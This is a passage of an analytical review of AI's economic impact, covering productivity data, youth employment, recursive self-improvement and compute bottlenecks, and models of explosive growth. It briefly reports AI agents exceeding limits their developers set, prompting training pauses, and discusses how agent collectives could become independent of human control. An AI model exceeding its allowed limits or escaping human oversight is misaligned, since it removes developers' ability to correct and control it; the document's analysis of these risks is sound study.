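Managers report similar trouble in other kinds of work. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the consultant Brian Elliott describes employees who report gains while their companies see no results. One executive inherited a $10 million bill for AI with no clear account of what the money had bought. Some banks have held back because they might have to pay if an AI agent misuses a customer's account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors that resistance to change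 within organisations was an obstacle to its growth. Anthropic had an interest in selling more AI, but companies do not usually invent obstacles in documents for investors.

Peck also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says that AI has brought no financial return to large American companies outside technology. His evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. This is a rough test, because competition could force companies to pass savings on to customers through lower prices, which would leave margins flat even if AI were working well.

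Estimates in Realtid's article put AI's contribution to economy-wide productivity growth at about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. That would be substantial if it lasted, but it is small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Williams Quips Economist Jobs Are Safe as AI Shift Unfolds* reports that in May 2026 Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, could see AI everywhere except in the aggregate productivity statistics. The statistics may not yet capture part of the benefit, as in a productivity J-curve.

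### Young workers

AI may change who gets hired before it changes national productivity. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have tracked employment by age and occupation using the records of a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no general loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

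Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the researchers controlled for anything that affected all workers at a firm equally and still found a gap of 13 percent. A general slump at particular firms is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not rule out a slump that hit junior programmers at every firm.

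Other evidence suggests weaker effects. Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, said that most industries had reduced their headcount over the previous year regardless of how much they used AI. This suggested to him a cause broader than AI, though businesses had also told him that AI was replacing new hiring. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbots to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Yale Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release.

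These results can all be true, because a fall in hiring for a few entry-level jobs would barely affect average earnings or the overall mix of occupations. The Danish and Yale studies also end before the better coding agents of late 2025 and 2026. The payroll study is a credible warning about one group, but weak evidence that AI is replacing workers in general.

If the gap is real, it complicates the direction claim. He and colleagues cite experiments in writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained most from AI, contrary to Toyama's amplification thesis. At the software company, junior and senior engineers gained about the same. Yet employers may respond to such tools by hiring fewer beginners. AI could then narrow the gap between colleagues while widening the one between people with jobs and people looking for their first.

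Researchers at the Atlanta Fed, whose work Realtid also describes, see a longer-term risk. Junior employees learn their profession by doing its simpler tasks. A firm that automates those tasks saves money now but may later lack experienced people, including those it needs to check AI's work.

### Who sets the pace

Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, in November 2026 that firms set the pace of AI adoption and that the use of AI is "wide but shallow". They also raised the possibility of a "China shock" for white-collar workers. The phrase refers to the loss of jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, which severely damaged American factory towns while the national economy kept growing. AI could similarly affect some workers suddenly even if the average pace of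 change is slow.

Warsh was more hopeful at a San Francisco Fed conference that month. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could speed up innovation itself and keep growth well above its long-run average. Some panellists thought the United States might outpace other economies because it applies new technology faster, according to CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*. They were speculating about the future, but if they are right, that would be good evidence for the pace claim, since firms in most rich countries can buy much the same models.

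The record so far is consistent with people taking up generative AI quickly while organisations reorganise around it slowly. ChatGPT spread fast, but the gains in profits and productivity have been smaller than we would expect if every stage of the change were fast. The pace claim is therefore right about economic results but wrong about first use.

Slow change may not take decades everywhere, however. The software company changed how it checked code in less than a year, while many factory owners took twenty or thirty years to rearrange their machines. The software company had few old buildings or rules in its way and an unlimited budget for tools. Banks and hospitals have good reason to take longer, because they must answer for every payment or diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is more plausible for them than for software.

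Some of the delay since 2022 was also technical, because early chatbots could not do much of the work that agents were doing by 2026. Employers who waited were therefore not simply resisting change. Firms have had capable agents and failed to profit from them for closer to one year than four, which is too short a time to show whether reorganisation will take five years or thirty.

Firms have not yet tested on a large scale whether AI can do whole jobs. If it can, new companies with very few employees should begin to take business from established ones. The pace of change would then depend less on how quickly managers reorganise existing firms and more on whether customers, insurers and regulators are willing to deal with the new ones.

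## AI systems doing AI research

An AI developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers, insurers or regulators to trust it. If that model helps build a better one, and the better one does the same, AI could improve very quickly while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to use an earlier version. The pace claim is therefore most likely to fail for AI research, the activity on which Good's predicted intelligence explosion depends.

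### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that human intelligence is mostly in civilisation, including its books, computers and science, and only partly in brains. No person could build a superhuman AI alone, and Chollet thought a superhuman AI could not build a better one alone either. Civilisation already improves itself, since people use better tools to make even better ones, but this has not caused an intelligence explosion.

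Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered François Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the institute published.

One step in Chollet's argument is that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than the theorem assumes. His example was an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased, which puts the chance of another head after M heads and N tails at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). That is one half before the first toss and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule would fail in a world where the past was no guide to the future, but it works for a coin with any fixed bias, and a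 person who can also spot repeating patterns can predict more kinds of sequence. Yudkowsky's reply succeeds, because the theorem sets no useful limit on AI in a world with regularities.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances, and concluded that the environment holds people back more than their brains do. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all much alike, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide to what a large difference in intelligence can do. Brains do matter, since chimpanzees never built a civilisation. But a good brain was not enough to produce one, since people with brains much like today's lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or cities.

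If intelligence depends on culture, an AI might need a long period of human help to improve. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself and in three days went beyond everything people had learned about the board game Go. AlphaZero also surpassed human knowledge of chess through self-play. AI research is easier to speed up than a drug trial because its experiments run on computers and often produce a clear score, but it is harder to speed up than a game because a large experiment can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks.

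Yudkowsky doubted that groups are as powerful as Chollet thought. He noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. This is weak evidence about science, where people can divide up a problem and do not have to agree on every step. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

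Chollet's final claim was that civilisation's self-improvement produces only linear progress. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, because researchers need ever more training and find it harder to coordinate. MIRI's reply cites world economic output, which has grown exponentially. This refutes the claim that all such progress is linear, but exponential growth at a steady rate is not an explosion, in which the rate itself rises. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed bureaucracy.

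He then imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who still had to wait for computers to finish their experiments, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. Nobody can check that number, but the disagreement depends on it. The more extra thinking adds to AI research when everything else stays the same, the more likely it is that Yudkowsky is right rather than Chollet.

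### When a feedback loop accelerates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this question into a condition, stated in elasticities, that researchers can compare with data. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If 1 percent more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3.

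Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. Higher efficiency affects the search for further improvements in two ways. It makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI can help more with the search. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computing power if:

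s + r × c > 1

The elasticities s and r measure how strongly new improvements respond to the efficiency already achieved and to AI capability, respectively, while the elasticity c measures how strongly AI capability responds to efficiency. The critical value is 1 because efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only if yearly improvements grow in proportion to it.

In an invented example, s and c are both 0.5. If r is 0.6, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If AI becomes more useful in research and r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

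| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1.0 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

If the total stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so the total would have to fall at some point.

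The condition contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would certainly follow once a machine could design better machines. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if each improvement were hard enough to find. Economists have found that s is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

A period of acceleration can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. The parts it cannot help with then limit overall progress, just as the other steps in producing software limit the gain from faster coding.

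Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI research currently meets the condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Under their assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The researchers put the actual gain in engineers' productivity at about 9 percent for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's best model of February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. The researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

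But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, the recent gain would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. If the true total gain were only twofold, the same calculation would give 9 percent. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that AI research was not accelerating itself on average over that period, but poor evidence about the last few months.

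### People, chips and data

People could be a bottleneck in AI research if they remain better than AI at some necessary part of it, such as choosing which questions are worth asking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this possibility. Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a mediocre AI may not match one good researcher.

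In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The computing power it needs for the tasks it already does must also fall fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to cover the added tasks.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence. AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 percent of them, efficiency rose fast enough in 56 percent, and both happened in 49 percent. He warns that this last figure is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. He also left out the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look too easy, and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make it look too hard.

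Tadepalli's result is compatible with the 9 percent estimate because he asks whether recent trends would eventually make the loop strong enough, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it already is.

Computing power is a bottleneck if better thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easy with this equation:

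ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

K is computing power for research, H is the number of employees, w is average pay and p is the price of computing. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that if pay doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee. A value above 1 suggests that enough research labour, including AI labour, could make up for a shortage of chips.

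They then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment needed more computing power, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, which makes an explosion without more chips implausible.

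Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over the years could distort both estimates, especially the second. The answer also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. An AI that was unusually good at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones would need fewer chips.

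The last bottleneck is data. Some researchers think that most improvements credited to algorithms came from better training data, such as cleaner text. Developers can probably gain from filtering text only once, but AI may be able to help create new exercises for models to learn from. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could speed up in such narrow fields before it does in work that is harder to check. An explosion in AI research might then produce superhuman programmers while AI improved only slowly at running a school. In that case, the pace claim would be false for software but still true for most of the economy.

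### What the laboratories report

Much of the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic published some of its figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and in September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. As Tadepalli describes it, staff at Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only overall shares, so nobody outside the company can check the individual categories.

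| Self-reported measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| How often Claude beat Anthropic's researchers at research decisions | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
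| Share of OpenAI's research computing that its internal coding agents used | – | 100 times higher in July 2026 than six months earlier |

These numbers rose fast, but none of them measures how much faster AI is improving. OpenAI's figure, for example, measures what the company spends on coding agents, not what it discovers with them. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Even if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 35 percent faster. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the real gain could be larger.

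In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

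In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. The study covers only two cases, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the findings fit the companies' accounts of their own systems, in which AI has taken over much of the coding while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

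For now, people are a bottleneck even in AI research, the activity where AI depends on them least. This supports the pace claim only weakly, because the limit seems to be AI's abilities. A laboratory with a good automated researcher would have every reason to use it at once.

### A society of agents

Chollet thought the social nature of intelligence made an intelligence explosion impossible. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work in a research team at Google, start from nearly the same idea but expect an explosion. They think the usual picture of a single machine mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence happened when individuals combined into larger groups. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that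 no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

They expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same. They cite as evidence their own finding that some AI models, when reasoning at length, produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that strengthening the debate made answers more accurate. This finding is suggestive, but a debate inside one model's reasoning is very different from a society.

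Evans and colleagues appear at first to support the ceiling claim, that no technology can replace or escape the human social network. They describe eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and write that "humans remain in the loop". They want institutions in which people and agents hold defined roles and check each other, as judges and lawyers do in a courtroom.

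But they also expect most of the minds in this society to be non-biological, and they give no reason why it would need people. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* suggests that it might not. In it, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that varied groups make discoveries because they search more widely and do not settle too early on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived only because a few researchers kept working on it. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that these advantages come from the structure of hard problems rather than from anything specifically human, so a varied group of AI agents could have them too.

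Even if Chollet is right that intelligence always needs a society, that society could consist of machines, so his premise does not establish the ceiling claim. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), informally defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and one of the four routes it describes is a large collective of agents. The report adds that obstacles usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin.

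A network of agents would become independent of the human one only if it no longer needed anything that people control. At present it needs chips, electricity and money, all of which come from human organisations. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that understood biology well enough could design living machinery to make what it needed, and would then have little use for the rest of the economy. No existing system is known to be close to this. Evans and colleagues are therefore describing a society that is still inside the human network, but they recommend that "humans remain in the loop" without showing that this is unavoidable.

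### Pauses and competition

People have already interrupted the loop, after incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

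The pauses show that developers can still stop the process and will do so when they are worried enough, but not that anyone can hold it back for long. By one common measure, the length of task that the leading models can complete, AI capability has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a two-week pause delays progress by about a tenth of the doubling time.

Some of the companies' leaders want a slower pace. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, which is much easier to keep than a commitment to slow down.

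Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should limit efficiency gains. In his model, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion at his central estimates. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, since an efficiency improvement can be a few lines of code. Data centres are much easier to block. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If experiments need as many chips as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, town councils may be able to slow the loop by blocking data centres.

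Competition discourages pauses in development, as Dafoe's argument about rival states would predict. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Rivals may overtake a company that pauses alone, so longer pauses would probably need an agreement that rivals could verify.

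### Reacting to a singularity before it happens

Expecting an explosion can change what happens. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) compares this to a bank run, where even a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. It could come before the technology does, or without it.

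He means a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI, not ordinary protest or slow regulation. He imagines conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. If such a movement stopped AI development, the prediction of a singularity would have helped to prevent one.

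The events of 2026 only partly fit this idea. The pauses were responses to what AI agents had already done, though fear of what later models might do probably made companies act sooner. Jedlička also doesn't say how large a change of direction would count as a social singularity, and he thinks the timing of such upheavals is nearly unpredictable. Without a threshold set in advance, anyone could call a large protest a social singularity afterwards.

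His mechanism is still a serious problem for forecasts that extend a curve of technical progress and leave out how people will react to it. Those reactions can also speed AI up, as Jedlička acknowledges. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories pay for most of their spending with investors' money rather than what they earn, so the chips and researchers behind the loop depend heavily on what investors expect AI to become. If investors lost confidence, the laboratories would have to cut back even if their models were still improving.

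## Predictions of explosive economic growth

Faster AI research would speed up growth in the rest of the economy only if people or machines used the better AI models to produce more houses, food and medical care. Economists' models of how machines, ideas and human work combine show what AI would have to do to transform a whole economy within years.

### From 2 percent to 30 percent

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electricity, engines and the internet arrived in that time without raising that growth rate. At 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years.

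*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a definition of "transformative AI" as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in less than three years. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher who used this definition, put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

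Some forecasters now expect explosive growth sooner. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). His estimate is low because he thinks firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that the savings measured so far come mostly from the easy ones. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

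For output to grow by 30 percent a year, machines would have to do nearly all the work that now needs people. An economy can build more machines as it gets richer, but its supply of workers grows slowly. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens when machines can make more machines without human labor. It is harder to work out what happens while machines can do most tasks but not all.

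### Why slow tasks hold back fast ones

The most detailed answer comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary, which combine like this:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is the importance of that task. Σ means the sum over all tasks, and Z covers other influences on productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can compensate for having none of another. If σ is below 1, any task can be a weak link, because a limit on that task keeps total output finite even if all the others become unlimited.

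Either people or machines can do each task:

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour used on the task, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how productive each is at it. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it.

The formula is simplest when σ is one half. Leaving out Z, it becomes:

Y = 1 / (Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ)

The arithmetic is the same as in the software release example, where instant coding did not reduce the time people spent on testing and approval. Suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, while the inputs to the other tasks stay the same. The terms for the free tasks drop out of the sum, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. If the free tasks made up half of all costs, output would double, and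 at 90 percent it would rise tenfold.

The 2 percent figure covers only tasks that software already does. If AI lets software take over the work of accountants or teachers, s becomes much larger. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider unlimited automation of all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output would rise by a little under a fifth.

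Jones and Tonetti choose a low value of σ for two reasons. First, studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower still because those studies also pick up the effect of automating new tasks. The second reason is the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes very cheap takes a smaller share of spending, as computing has.

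### The last few tasks

The example so far keeps everyone in the same job, but in a real economy, people whose tasks become free can move to the tasks that remain. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and ten workers on each, output rises tenfold if machines make nine of the tasks free. If the 90 workers from those tasks then join the ten on the last task, it gets ten times as much labour and output rises tenfold again. With equal tasks and σ at one half, the total gain is a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

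| Share of tasks that become free | Workers stay put (σ = 0.5) | Freed workers move (σ = 0.5) | Freed workers move (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

The last tasks to be automated matter most. In the third column, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100, and automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by 100 again. Automating the final 1 percent removes the limit on output.

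These are extreme cases, because no automated task is really free, and a typist whose job has been automated may be a poor electrician. But they show that weak links alone do not rule out a transformation. A country that became 27 times as rich within ten years would be transformed, even if people still did a tenth of its tasks. A forecast of slow growth therefore also requires the assumption that machines will take a long time to reach 90 percent of tasks.

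Once they get there, the remaining tasks determine how fast output can keep growing. If people must always do some of these tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at about half a percent a year. They chose the number by judgement, partly because a graduate today is probably not much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

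### Two futures from one model

To gauge the pace of automation, the two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the necessary tasks in several American industries and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they improved at their own tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

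In the model, switching from a worker to a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine improves and the worker would not have. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". It relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how American firms worked in the 1950s, which are weak evidence for a measurement that affects the result so much. When they assume that automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the machines' yearly advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

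The paper's 29 March 2026 version has two main scenarios. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the 3.6-point rate. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been without acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people at the computer industry's past rate of 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy.

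A single number, Φ, largely explains why the scenarios differ so much:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. The critical value is 1, as in the condition for AI research. The first scenario gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and the second gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2.

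An explosion could still be centuries away after Φ crosses the critical value. If machines took over 2 percent of human tasks a year instead of 1.7, Φ would be about 1.1. A rough formula in the paper gives the time to an explosion as 1/((Φ − 1) × growth rate of income per person), or about 400 years at 2 percent growth. The same formula gives 23 years for the fast scenario, but the explosion takes about 40 years in the full simulation because the last human tasks slow it down.

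The numbers are still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 to 13 percent, and by July Bayesian Investor was discussing a version with σ at 0.2. The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent a year. The United States has not sustained that rate since, so the scenario's dates are probably too early even if its logic is right.

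The growth forecasts from these models are an imperfect test of the pace claim, because goods that become very cheap make up only a small share of national output, as computing does now. If AI made private lessons, legal advice and films free, people's lives might change a great deal while measured growth stayed modest.

### Is the model too slow?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, because a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040. The fast scenario only partly addresses his objection.

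One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, firms would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Sharov and Gordon used almost the same observation, that solving one problem exposes the next, to explain why civilisation as a whole advances slowly. Coey argues that each problem might take much less time to solve than before. That depends on the constraint, since research can produce a better robot hand but cannot easily change the law.

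Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third way to do a task, alongside machines and people. Companies could create more of them just by investing, and they could do some of the work now limited by slow-growing human labour. He also doubts that the numbers the model treats as fixed will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, in which case the past relationship between research spending and new ideas would be a poor guide to the future. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

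Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the speed. The post argues that about a decade ago AI crossed a threshold from systems that do one thing to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. The post expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and says ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and how slowly people improve would no longer matter.

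The point about the data is fair. The prediction about robots is less secure, because it extends a trend in computer-based tasks to physical ones. The post cites research on robot dexterity, but a robot that can tie a shoelace in a laboratory is far less capable than one that can rewire an occupied house. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a successful desert race in 2005. But for most of that time the cars lacked the general learning methods that Bayesian Investor has in mind, so they may also be a misleading precedent.

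### Research networks and robot factories

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth with a model in which progress in one research field speeds up progress in others. For example, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

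In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI is assumed to do all software research and only 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This result reportedly holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The two sides disagree about that condition. Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth once machines have taken over the last weak links, and Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks matter if automation is slow. The six-year figure counts from when AI does all software research, which has not happened yet. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

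In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, and robots to drive a rapid industrial expansion that needs few people. If robots and automated factories could build a complete copy of themselves each year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years.

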